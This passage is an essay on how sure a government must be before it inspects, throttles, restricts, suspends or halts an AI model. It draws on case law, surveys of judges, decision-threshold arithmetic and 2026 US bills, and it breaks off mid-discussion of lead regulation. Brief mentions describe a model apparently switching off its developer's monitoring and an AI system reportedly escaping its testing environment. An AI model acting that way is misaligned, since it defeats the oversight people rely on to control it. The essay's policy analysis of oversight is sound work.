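# Standards of Proof for Government Intervention in AI Systems, from Inspection to Full Halt

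## Standards of proof and the steps they would govern

A standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be of a fact before acting on it. It usually rises with what is at stake. A police officer, for example, needs less evidence to stop someone in the street than a jury needs to convict. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules that let governments intervene in AI systems, and each rule needs its own standard. Suppose an official has signs that a model already in wide use is dangerous. For example, it may have given a tester useful advice on growing a pathogen, or it appears from its logs to have switched off part of its developer's monitoring. The official could inspect the model, slow it down, close it to some users, suspend it for a few weeks or stop it altogether. How sure must the official be before taking each of these steps?

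In June 2026 the US government acted against two AI models without answering that question in public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of AI legislation by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, both made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic then blocked the models for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the government had given no public explanation. Outsiders therefore could not tell what officials feared or how good their evidence was.

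### Standard, burdens and review

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker to a required level of certainty, called the standard of proof. Whoever bears this burden loses if the evidence falls short of that standard. The burden of production is the lighter duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider an issue at all. The standard of review applies only when someone challenges an agency's decision in court, and it determines how closely the judges re-examine that decision.

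Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for fear that it will help someone build a biological weapon, and the developer could ask for a hearing. The Secretary would bear the burden of persuasion at the hearing, so the Secretary should lose if the evidence leaves the hearing officer undecided. The standard of proof would be "adequate evidence".

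Suppose the developer replies that a new filter catches every dangerous request. The hearing officer could reasonably refuse to discuss the filter until the developer produces evidence that it exists and works, such as test results. The developer would then bear a burden of production. The bill contains no rule on this point, but such hearings commonly run this way. Once the developer has produced the results, the Secretary still has to persuade the officer that the model is dangerous with the filter in place.

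If the Secretary wins and makes the order final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. Under the bill, the judge may set the order aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The judge reviews only whether the Secretary stayed within the law, considered the evidence sensibly and gave coherent reasons, and does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

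How well a standard of proof protects developers also depends on who applies it and how closely courts review the decision. A statute could require very strong evidence but still protect developers poorly if the agency seeking the order also judges whether the evidence is strong enough and the courts review its decision only lightly. A modest standard applied by an independent judge may protect them better.

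### The standards, from lowest to highest

Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard in common use. Its leading case is *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which arose from a street stop in Cleveland in 1963. A detective, Martin McFadden, watched two men take turns walking past a shop window, peering in and going back to confer, making about a dozen trips between them. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted down their clothes and found guns. The US Supreme Court upheld the stop and the search. It held that an officer needs more than a hunch and must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify the intrusion. Later courts named this test reasonable suspicion.

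*Terry* is useful outside policing because of the kind of evidence McFadden had. Each trip to look in the shop window was innocent on its own, but the repetition made the trips suspicious. Early evidence about an AI model will often be similar, consisting of odd log entries that mean little individually.

Canadian courts have distinguished between suspicion and belief with particular care. In *R v Chehil* (2013), police singled out a suitcase that had arrived in Halifax on an overnight flight from Vancouver. Its owner was travelling alone on a one-way ticket, which he had bought late and with cash, and had checked only one bag. A sniffer dog reacted to the suitcase, and police found cocaine inside. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the search. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis explained that reasonable grounds to suspect and reasonable grounds to believe both require objective facts that a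 court can examine afterwards, but suspicion requires only a reasonable possibility of crime, while belief requires a reasonable probability.

"Probability" here means something less than "more likely than not". The same court had already addressed the standard in *Mugesera v Canada* (2005), when Canada wanted to deport Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan politician, over an inflammatory speech he gave in 1992. It held that reasonable grounds to believe require more than mere suspicion but less than the ordinary civil standard. The belief must have an objective basis in compelling and credible information.

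*Mugesera* also set a limit that drafters of AI rules would do well to copy. The judges applied the lower standard only to facts: whether Mugesera gave the speech, what message it carried, and what was happening around him at the time. Whether a speech of that kind amounts to a crime against humanity was a question of law, and the government had to be right about it; reasonable grounds were not enough. Under the same rule for AI, an official might need only reasonable grounds to believe that a model had walked a user through a particular laboratory procedure, but would have to be right that the statute covers such help.

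The nearest American standard is probable cause. Its modern definition, from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), is "a fair probability" that a search will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime. The case began with an anonymous letter to the police of Bloomingdale, Illinois, accusing a local couple of dealing in drugs from Florida. According to the letter, the wife would drive down, leave the car to be loaded and fly home, and the husband would fly down and drive it back. The letter proved nothing by itself, but the police checked the travel plans, found that most of them were right and got a search warrant. Until then, courts had asked separately whether an informant was reliable and how the informant knew. The Supreme Court abandoned this two-part test and told judges to consider all the circumstances together.

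A regulator that received an anonymous warning from inside an AI laboratory would be in much the same position as the Bloomingdale police. It might know nothing about the writer, but it could check details such as the date of a test or the version of a model, and give the rest of the warning more weight if those proved correct.

Preponderance of the evidence, which British and Canadian lawyers call the balance of probabilities, means more likely than not. It is the usual standard in civil cases. It has also been the default in formal hearings before US federal agencies since *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), in which the Supreme Court applied it to securities fraud. Lord Hoffmann explained how the standard works in *Re B* (2008), a British case about the care of children. When a legal rule depends on a fact, the judge must find either that it happened or that it did not, and cannot find that it might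 have happened. If the judge cannot tell, the party with the burden of persuasion loses, and the law treats the fact as not having happened.

That all-or-nothing quality fits awkwardly with danger, which is already a matter of probability. An official may be quite sure that a model carries a small risk of catastrophe, or unsure whether it carries a large one. "More likely than not" means something different in each case, so a statute has to specify which one it means.

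Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence. In *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), a dispute over river water, the US Supreme Court described it as evidence that makes a claim "highly probable". In an earlier case, *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court considered why a standard between the civil and criminal ones might be needed. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital. He argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance was enough.

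Courts make mistakes, and Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of those mistakes between the two sides. Under a preponderance of the evidence they share the risk about equally, which is fair in a dispute over money. In a criminal trial society takes on almost all of it, because it would rather free the guilty than jail the innocent. Burger placed Addington's case between the two. A person whom the state locks up by mistake suffers much more than the state does if it fails to prove its case, so he thought the state should carry more of the risk than it would under a preponderance. But he rejected proof beyond a reasonable doubt, reasoning that psychiatric diagnosis is so fallible that a state might never be able to prove to that level that anyone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.

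Both parts of the argument in *Addington* help in choosing a standard for AI, but they do not settle the choice, and neither makes an easy case for requiring clear and convincing evidence. A forecast that a model will contribute to a disaster is hardly more certain than a psychiatrist's forecast about a patient, so a very high standard could leave the government unable ever to act. Burger also required more than a preponderance of the evidence because the individual had more to lose than the state. With a dangerous model, the public may have more to lose than the developer, since the developer loses revenue while the public may lose lives. But a mistaken order can also hurt many people who rely on the model, and a government can use the power against a company it dislikes.

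Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the criminal standard and the highest one. Among the rules considered here, it matters only when the state prosecutes someone, for instance for defying an order.

Legislators do not always use these names. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report an incident once it has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one occurred, and a person who sues one of the bill's licensed auditors over an injury must prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". The bill does not define "adequate evidence", the Secretary's standard, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Trahan, refers only to the Secretary's burden of "justifying the order". The phrase is already used in federal contracting, where an agency can suspend a company from winning government contracts on adequate evidence. The contracting rules define it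 as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that something happened, and in *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972) a federal appeals court compared it to probable cause. If judges read the AI bill the same way, the Secretary could win that hearing on evidence well short of a preponderance.

### The measures, from mildest to most severe

Five measures come up again and again, here in rising order of severity:

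- Inspection: officials or outside experts examine the model, its records and its safeguards while it goes on running.
- Throttling: the developer cuts the system's speed, its computing power or its number of users without stopping it.
- Restriction: the developer switches off one capability, or closes the system to one group of users.
- Provisional suspension: the system stops for a short time, before the developer has had a full hearing.
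- Full halt: all use of the system stops, and its development too if the order goes that far, until the developer meets stated conditions.

The order is only rough. A year of heavy throttling may harm users more than a two-day suspension, and the harm from either depends on what people were using the system for. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another House bill, seems to reflect this. Its list of possible measures runs from throttling to shutdown, like this one, but also includes moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system. A hospital that can switch to last year's model loses far less from a halt than one with no fallback. The bill would also require the government to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

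### Four texts on AI

Of the four texts that matter most here, only the EU AI Act is law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and CSIS dates its enactment to June 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by ordering a model off the market.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill would require outside audits of the largest developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Co-sponsor Erin Houchin argued for it by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan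 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). State legislators had been dropping the idea. California's S.B. 1047 of 2024 contained a shutdown duty, but the governor vetoed the bill, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

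Both House bills will lapse if they do not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks the FRONTIER Act, listed no action on the bill after the day it was introduced and referred to two committees. That month Semafor reported that the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that three senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were still drafting.

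Anthropic's draft bill has not got even that far. Politico published it on 16 October 2026, while the company was circulating it among lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The 37-page text had no sponsor or bill number, its findings section was empty, and it did not mention Anthropic (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, soon confirmed that the draft was Anthropic's. He said it put into legislative language proposals the company had already made in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called on governments to take legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part that would override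 state laws.

Much of the dispute over the draft has been about proof. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode added that the draft did not also tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. In the terms of *Addington*, the draft would have the judge consider the risk of blocking a model by mistake but not the risk of mistakenly failing to block one.

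Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", though one low enough for the government to use the power when it needs to. He compared this to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and rejects the comparison. He argues that those dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take the model down first and argue about it afterwards. He too wants developers to have a quick route to court, but he and Cimino disagree over whether the government must prove its case before or after the model stops.

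## How much certainty each standard demands, and how much it should

Whether the government must prove its case before or after a model is halted, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Statutes set the standard with phrases such as "reasonable grounds" or "clear and convincing evidence". Lawyers largely agree on which phrases demand more certainty, but not on how much more. The US Supreme Court has refused to supply numbers, holding in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause cannot be expressed as a percentage. Researchers have therefore asked judges how much certainty they think each phrase requires.

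### What judges take the standards to mean

In an early poll, Judge Jack Weinstein of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York asked the judges of his district to put percentages on several standards of proof. He printed ten sets of answers in *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a case about how well prosecutors must prove what they allege at sentencing. All ten judges put a preponderance of the evidence at 50% or slightly above. The eight who gave a figure for clear and convincing evidence ranged from 60% to 75%, averaging about two-thirds. The nine who gave one for proof beyond reasonable doubt ranged from 76% to 95%, averaging 86%. One judge's threshold for conviction was therefore only a percentage point above what another required for clear and convincing evidence.

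In *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) sent a similar questionnaire to every federal judge. Of the 195 who responded, between 164 and 175 answered for each standard. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* surveyed 124 more judges, nearly all from state trial courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The table gives the averages from both surveys.

| Standard | Federal judges, 1981: average | Mostly state judges, 2007–12: average | Standard deviation, 2007–12 |
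|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

The averages for the three trial standards hardly moved in 30 years. Judges agree much less on the two lower standards. For reasonable suspicion, the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, is so large that one judge might require 20% certainty and the next 65%. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) concluded that different judges would therefore reach different results on the same facts. This matters for AI because a regulator would probably take its early steps under one of the two lower standards.

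Probable cause is supposed to require less than a preponderance, but 88 of the 166 judges who gave McCauliff a figure for it put it at 50% or more. So even if courts treat the FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" as akin to probable cause, many judges would require about as much proof as they do in an ordinary civil case.

Drafters who want their own standard should hesitate to invent a new phrase for it. The Supreme Court treats "probable cause" and "reasonable cause" as the same thing, but the judges McCauliff surveyed rated the second about four points lower. They also rated "preponderance of the evidence" nearly three points above "more probable than not", even though the first is defined as the second. McCauliff thought each new phrase would only confuse the people who had to apply it.

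The surveys have weaknesses. Judges filled in a form with no case in front of them, and several told McCauliff that they did not think in percentages. One left reasonable suspicion blank because he had "never heard of this one". The later survey sampled whoever was attending the conferences.

### Words or numbers

A statute might work better if it stated its standard of proof as a number rather than a phrase. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested this in 1985 on students who acted as jurors in mock trials. Some students received the legal definitions, and their verdicts did not change with the standard. Others received the standards as percentages (51%, 71% and 91%), and they found for the plaintiff less often as the number rose, as the law intends. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, Kagehiro's later review of such studies, reports that definitions combining a number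 with the legal wording worked as well.

In 1976, however, Norbert Kerr and colleagues changed verdicts by changing only the wording of the standard. Among 645 students, those told that essentially any doubt was a reasonable one convicted least often. *Determinations of mental retardation*, an experiment with 139 undergraduates, found that both the standard and a numerical definition affected whether mock jurors judged a defendant to have an intellectual disability. But *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions* (McKinlay, 2017) found that adding "51%" to "more probable than not" did not bring 67 law students to the correct verdict when the evidence was itself a statistic. Evidence about AI models is often statistical, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter.

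Courts have occasionally used such figures. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington overturned a finding that a juvenile had committed a robbery, because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The court relied partly on Rita Simon and Linda Mahan's survey of judges, *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), in which even the least demanding third of the judges wanted 80% for a conviction. A dissenting judge called the effort "a search for fool's gold". When Simon asked judges whether trials should use percentages, almost all said no. Judge Richard Posner has argued that numerical probabilities help investors and scientists but are unlikely to help a jury.

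Posner's distinction supports using numbers here, because an official who assesses an AI model works more like a scientist than like a juror, with test results and technical staff to interpret them. Numbers can also accompany words without replacing them. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, yet members of the public who were surveyed put it between 65% and 75%. The researchers found that people understood best when they saw the word and the number together. An AI regulator could likewise keep the statutory phrase and publish guidance on roughly what probability it means.

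### Reasonable suspicion on New York's streets

Police use of reasonable suspicion shows how a low standard performs over millions of decisions. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, a lawsuit against the city by people whom its police had stopped, the judge set out undisputed figures (Scheindlin, 2013). Officers made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. About 6% ended in an arrest, 6% in a summons, and 88% in no further action.

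The suspicions behind that 88% may still have been reasonable, since one purpose of a stop is to let an innocent person explain. Frisks are a better test, because an officer may frisk someone only on reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous, and a frisk usually settles whether the person has a weapon. Officers found a weapon in 1.5% of 2.3 million frisks. If reasonable suspicion meant the 30% that McCauliff's judges had in mind, they should have found weapons about 20 times as often.

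Unlawful frisks could explain some of the gap, since Scheindlin found that at least 200,000 stops had lacked reasonable suspicion and thought the true number was probably far higher. But they can hardly explain all of it. The frisks turned up about 34,500 weapons. For lawful frisks to have found weapons 30% of the time, at most 115,000 frisks could have been lawful, even if those frisks found every weapon. The other 95% would have to have been unlawful. More likely, the suspicions that courts accept as reasonable are right much less often than judges suppose.

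The records also show how officers weakened the standard. *Terry v. Ohio* had required specific facts, but officers justified their stops by ticking boxes on a form, including "furtive movements" on about 42% of forms and "high crime area" on about 55%. The share of forms that named no suspected crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009. Just over half of the people stopped were Black, in a city whose population was 23% Black. Officers seized weapons in 1.0% of stops of Black people and 1.4% of stops of white people, which is what one would expect if they needed less evidence to stop a Black person. Scheindlin held that the city had violated both the ban on unreasonable searches and the guarantee of equal protection.

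Years of court supervision have not ended unlawful stops. Retired New York judges watched body-camera recordings of 1,543 stops from the spring of 2022 for the CUNY Institute for State and Local Governance's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025). They found 72% lawful and 19% unlawful, and could not agree on 7%. When officers had acted on their own observations, 46% of the stops were unlawful, compared with 11% when a caller, complainant or witness had prompted them. Police supervisors had reviewed 1,178 of the stops and found that 11 lacked reasonable suspicion, whereas the judges found 117.

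An AI regulator could make the same mistakes as a police force, even though it would make far fewer decisions and the companies it investigated would have good lawyers. Its staff could use standard wording in place of particular facts, and their superiors could approve nearly everything. The gap between 11 and 117 is a strong reason to have someone outside the agency check how it applies a low standard.

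### Working out a threshold

None of this tells a legislature how much certainty it ought to require. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *B* be the net harm that a measure averts when the danger is real, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Acting brings an average gain of *pB* and an average loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it makes sense to act when

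*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*. The decision threshold, the probability above which acting costs less on average than not acting, is therefore

*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a false alarm would cost $20 million and a missed danger $80 million, the threshold is 20 / 100, or 20%.

The formula also works in reverse. A standard of *p\** implies that the ratio *C*/*B*, which measures how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed danger, equals *p\** / (1 − *p\**). A standard of 50% implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. At 75%, roughly where judges put clear and convincing evidence, a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed danger. At 30%, it is about 0.43 times as bad. A criminal court that requires 90% treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. That is close to the English jurist William Blackstone's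 maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Dhami's *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* traces the 90% figure to that maxim.

A legislature that required clear and convincing evidence before any halt would therefore be deciding that stopping a safe model is three times as bad as leaving a dangerous one running. That ratio is harder to defend for halting a company's product than for confining a patient, as in *Addington*.

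Here *p* has to be the probability of the government's whole claim. Suppose a hearing officer thinks it 70% likely that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and 70% likely that the developer's filter would fail to stop it. If the two points are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49%. Under a 50% standard, the government therefore wins if the officer tests each point separately but loses if the officer tests them together. Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) avoids it by treating the preponderance standard as a ratio of two probabilities instead of a fixed 50% mark. That may suit a trial, but an official deciding whether to stop a model needs the 49%, because the harm from leaving it running depends on whether it is dangerous with its filter in place.

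The table shows how the threshold varies between measures for a hypothetical AI model that would do $1 billion of harm if the allegation is true and nobody acts. Each measure would prevent part of that harm, and its cost to users and the developer would be the same whether or not the allegation is true. *B* is the harm prevented minus that cost. Figures other than percentages are in millions of dollars.

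| Measure | Cost (*C*) | Harm prevented | *B* | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the measure above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 5 | 100 | 95 | 5% | – |
| Throttling | 45 | 300 | 255 | 15% | 20% |
| Restriction | 125 | 500 | 375 | 25% | 40% |
| Provisional suspension | 245 | 700 | 455 | 35% | 60% |
| Full halt | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 85% |

The last column matters more than the one before it. Compared with doing nothing, a full halt makes sense once the danger is more likely than not. But an official who can halt a model can usually suspend it instead. Going from a suspension to a halt prevents another $300 million of harm if the danger is real and costs another $255 million either way, so a halt is worth choosing over a suspension only if the probability of danger is above 85%. At a probability of 55%, halting the model would leave the public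 $50 million better off on average than doing nothing, while restricting it would leave them $150 million better off.

Different costs would move the thresholds and might also change the order of the measures. Nobody could apply five thresholds this finely, either. In *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, Clermont observes that the law could have used a continuum of standards for trials but has in practice settled on three. Two or three neighbouring measures might therefore have to share a standard.

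### When the possible harm is enormous

Now suppose the alleged danger is an engineered pandemic that would do $10 trillion of harm, and halting the model would cost $10 billion. The threshold falls to one in a thousand. If the harm were a thousand times greater, it would fall to one in a million. An official who could describe a bad enough disaster could then halt any model on almost no evidence, because hardly anyone can be sure that a powerful model's chance of causing it is below one in a million. Something must be wrong with using the formula this way, though it is not obvious what.

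A government should compare a full halt with narrower restrictions as well as with doing nothing. Suppose that switching off the model's answers on biology would cost $1 billion and prevent 99.9% of the harm. A full halt would prevent only $10 billion more harm and cost $9 billion more, so its threshold would be 90%. If the restriction prevented only 90% of the harm, the threshold for a halt would fall below 1%. The argument is then about how well the restriction works, which testers can investigate, rather than how terrible the disaster would be.

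It can also be worth stopping a model briefly while it is tested. Suppose the official thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, a two-day test would settle the question, and stopping the model during the test would cost $50 million. If a dangerous model had one chance in 10,000 of causing the disaster during the test, leaving it running would cost $10 million on average, and the official should let it run. If the chance were one in 1,000, the average cost would be $100 million, and the official should stop it. Mowshowitz's point that some mistakes can't be undone is strongest in cases like the second, and it supports a short stop during the test much better than an indefinite halt.

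The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight as the first. At a threshold of 0.1%, about 999 of every 1,000 halts ordered on evidence that only just reached it would be mistakes. The formula implies that the one correct halt makes up for the rest, but each mistake would do more harm than the last as users stopped believing the warnings and developers moved abroad or grew less willing to report problems. Scheindlin saw something similar in New York, where any single stop was a limited intrusion but people who were stopped routinely came to distrust the police. A false alarm may also cost lives if doctors or vaccine researchers depend on the model, so it is a mistake to let *B* grow without limit while holding *C* to a few lost sales.

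Officials can also abuse a standard of proof, because the official who wants to act is usually also the one who estimates *p* and *B*. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that a demanding standard is especially valuable when a government may be pursuing its political opponents, because such a government can concentrate its resources on a few targets and might even fabricate evidence. He admits that nobody can tell in advance which cases these are, and that requiring strong evidence in every case can have serious drawbacks. For AI, requiring evidence that an outsider can check may help more than a demanding standard. The government did not offer such evidence for its June directive against Anthropic's models. When an official asserts a harm without evidence, *p* should stay low, however grave the harm.

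Together these replies refute the idea that a large enough disaster justifies a halt on any suspicion, however weak. But they do not restore a fixed standard of 50% or 75%. The right threshold is still low when the harm would be vast and irreversible, no lesser measure would work, and there is no time to test.

### Deterrence and chilling

So far the threshold has depended only on the model in front of the official. Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, thinks it should often depend instead on how the standard affects people's behavior beforehand, because most legal rules exist to influence what people do before they reach a court. A rule that makes it easier to hold people liable deters some harmful acts, but it also discourages some useful ones, because people who have done nothing wrong know that a court may make a mistake. Kaplow would choose the standard that best balances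 these two effects.

That balance depends on how many people are close to changing their minds, and on how much good or harm their acts would do. Courts should demand very strong evidence when the harmful acts are minor and hard to deter and many useful acts are at risk. They should accept weak evidence when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and there is little useful activity to discourage. The likelihood that this particular defendant did wrong hardly affects the calculation. A tougher standard can even lead to more mistaken findings of liability, because it deters fewer people, so more harm occurs, the authorities open more investigations, and more innocent people get caught up in them.

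Kaplow treats rules about future conduct separately. When an agency licenses a driver, approves a drug or blocks a merger, it is mainly deciding whether something should go ahead, and here he comes back to the costs of the two mistakes. He compares two products:

(number of harmful cases) × (share of them that produce this evidence) × (harm − benefit)

(number of harmless cases) × (share of them that produce this evidence) × (benefit)

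If the first is larger, the agency should forbid the activity. Dividing both by the total number of cases that produce this evidence turns the product of the first two factors into *p* in the first line and 1 − *p* in the second. The results are *pB* and (1 − *p*)*C*, the two sides of the threshold formula.

The probability that a case is harmful, given the evidence, depends heavily on how common harmful cases are. In one of Kaplow's examples, a piece of evidence appears in 10% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. With 100 cases of each kind, two-thirds of the cases with that evidence are harmful. With 20 harmful cases and 100 harmless ones, only two-sevenths are. An official who forgot how rare dangerous AI models are would overrate every warning sign.

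Kaplow thinks agencies rarely apply a test of probability alone to these decisions because the consequences of each outcome so obviously matter. A driving examiner should want more assurance about someone who will drive a tanker of hazardous chemicals than about an ordinary driver. US courts likewise weigh the hardship to both sides before they grant a permanent injunction. Calvin complains that Anthropic's draft bill would have judges weigh only the harm of blocking an AI model. A judge under such a statute would know *C* but not *B*, and so could not work out a threshold.

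An order against an AI model belongs partly to each category because it prevents future harm and also warns others, as does suspending a drunk driver's licence, one of Kaplow's examples. If the government could halt models on modest evidence, developers might test more carefully before release, but they might also hold back useful models or avoid tests whose results could count against them. Kaplow adds the effects together in such mixed cases, so the best standard for a halt may be higher or lower than the formula gives for that model alone.

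Kaplow concedes the obvious objection that there are many factors, that they vary greatly from one setting to another, and that the data are not readily available. He replies that applying the preponderance standard properly takes much the same information, including how common the harmful cases are. That is a fair criticism of the preponderance standard, but it gives a legislator no figure to use. The legislator can at least ask which effect is likely to be larger.

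Another objection, about fairness, is that on Kaplow's account a court might penalise someone who is probably innocent in order to discourage others. He judges rules only by their effect on people's well-being and does not treat fairness to the individual as a separate constraint. Many lawyers would reject that approach for punishments, and the objection applies fully to a fine on an AI developer. It is weaker against a temporary order that protects the public without assigning blame, though the developer still loses money.

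The hardest problem in applying Kaplow's model to AI is its assumption that actors respond to the penalties they expect, and that those considering harmful acts are a separate group from those considering harmless ones. Developers often do not know which group they are in until they have tested their system. The threat of a halt cannot deter a company from releasing a dangerous system that it believes is safe, but it can give the company a reason to find out whether the system is safe, or to avoid finding out. If the developer produces most of the evidence, a low standard of proof for halting systems may leave officials with less evidence to act on, unless the law also requires testing or provides for outside auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers.

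## What fact the government has to prove

A legislature that chooses a standard of proof must also decide what fact or risk the government has to prove, which lawyers call the trigger. The trigger matters at least as much as the standard. If a statute let officials halt any AI model that carried "some risk", even proof beyond reasonable doubt would protect nobody, because every powerful model carries some risk.

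### Sure of a small risk, or unsure of a large one

Suppose a regulator receives two reports. In the first, testers say they are 80% sure that a model's safety filter fails on questions about pathogens. If they are right, the model has a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year, and if they are wrong, it has none. The second is an anonymous message alleging that terrorists have already used a different model to plan an attack. Officials think the allegation has a 2% chance of being true, but if it is true, they think the attack has an 80% chance of succeeding.

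The overall chance of disaster is 1.6% in both cases. If the stakes were equal, the decision threshold would give the same answer for both, but a court would not. Under a statute that required clear and convincing evidence of a 2% risk of catastrophe, the government would probably win the first case, since judges put that standard at about 75%. It would lose the second, because a 2% chance that an allegation is true falls far short of that standard. If the statute instead required clear and convincing evidence that a catastrophe will happen, the government would lose both.

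The second report warrants an urgent investigation, because investigators can look for the terrorists, and within days the 2% may fall almost to zero or rise almost to 100%. The first report warrants a repair, because more testing might raise the testers' confidence from 80% to 95%, but the model would still carry its 2% risk until someone repaired the filter or restricted the model.

A carelessly worded statute would let officials blur this difference, because people also use the word "risk" when they simply don't know whether something is dangerous. An official who knew almost nothing about a model could claim to be certain that there was a 2% risk it was dangerous. If that counted as proof, any suspicion would meet the highest standard. The statute should therefore require officials to prove the facts that create the risk, such as how often the filter fails and who is using the model,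 and to estimate the risk from those facts.

American law on sex offenders shows how much a vague trigger can matter. Many states can detain an offender indefinitely if he is "dangerous". Vars (2012), in *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, asked whether a 1% chance of a future crime could be clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness. Vars used decision theory, with assumptions that favoured the government, to calculate the lowest likelihood of reoffending that could justify detention under the Constitution. Only one of the 20 jurisdictions that detain sex offenders this way required a likelihood close to that minimum. Vars concluded that the Constitution requires an approach that combines the standard of proof with the definition of "dangerous".

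### Asbestos, lead and benzene

US courts faced the same problem in the 1970s, when agencies began to regulate pollutants whose effects nobody fully understood. The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The federal government and several states argued that the waste contained fibres like those of asbestos, which can cause cancer in workers who inhale it. People in Duluth and other towns drank the lake water, but nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres was harmful. After a 139-day trial, a district judge ordered the company to stop its discharges immediately, which would have closed the plant.

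In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the order but changed its terms. The judges could not say that harm was more likely than not. They found only "a reasonable medical concern for the public health", based on what they called an "acceptable but unproved medical theory". That was enough to make the company stop, but because the danger was not imminent, the court gave it a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land. The company had to start reducing its air emissions immediately because the evidence about those was stronger. The plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore, according to Resources' *compromise on taconite*, so a mistaken closure would have been expensive.

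The next year's case was about lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years. People also took in lead from food and old paint, so no one could isolate the effect of car exhaust. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was "probable".

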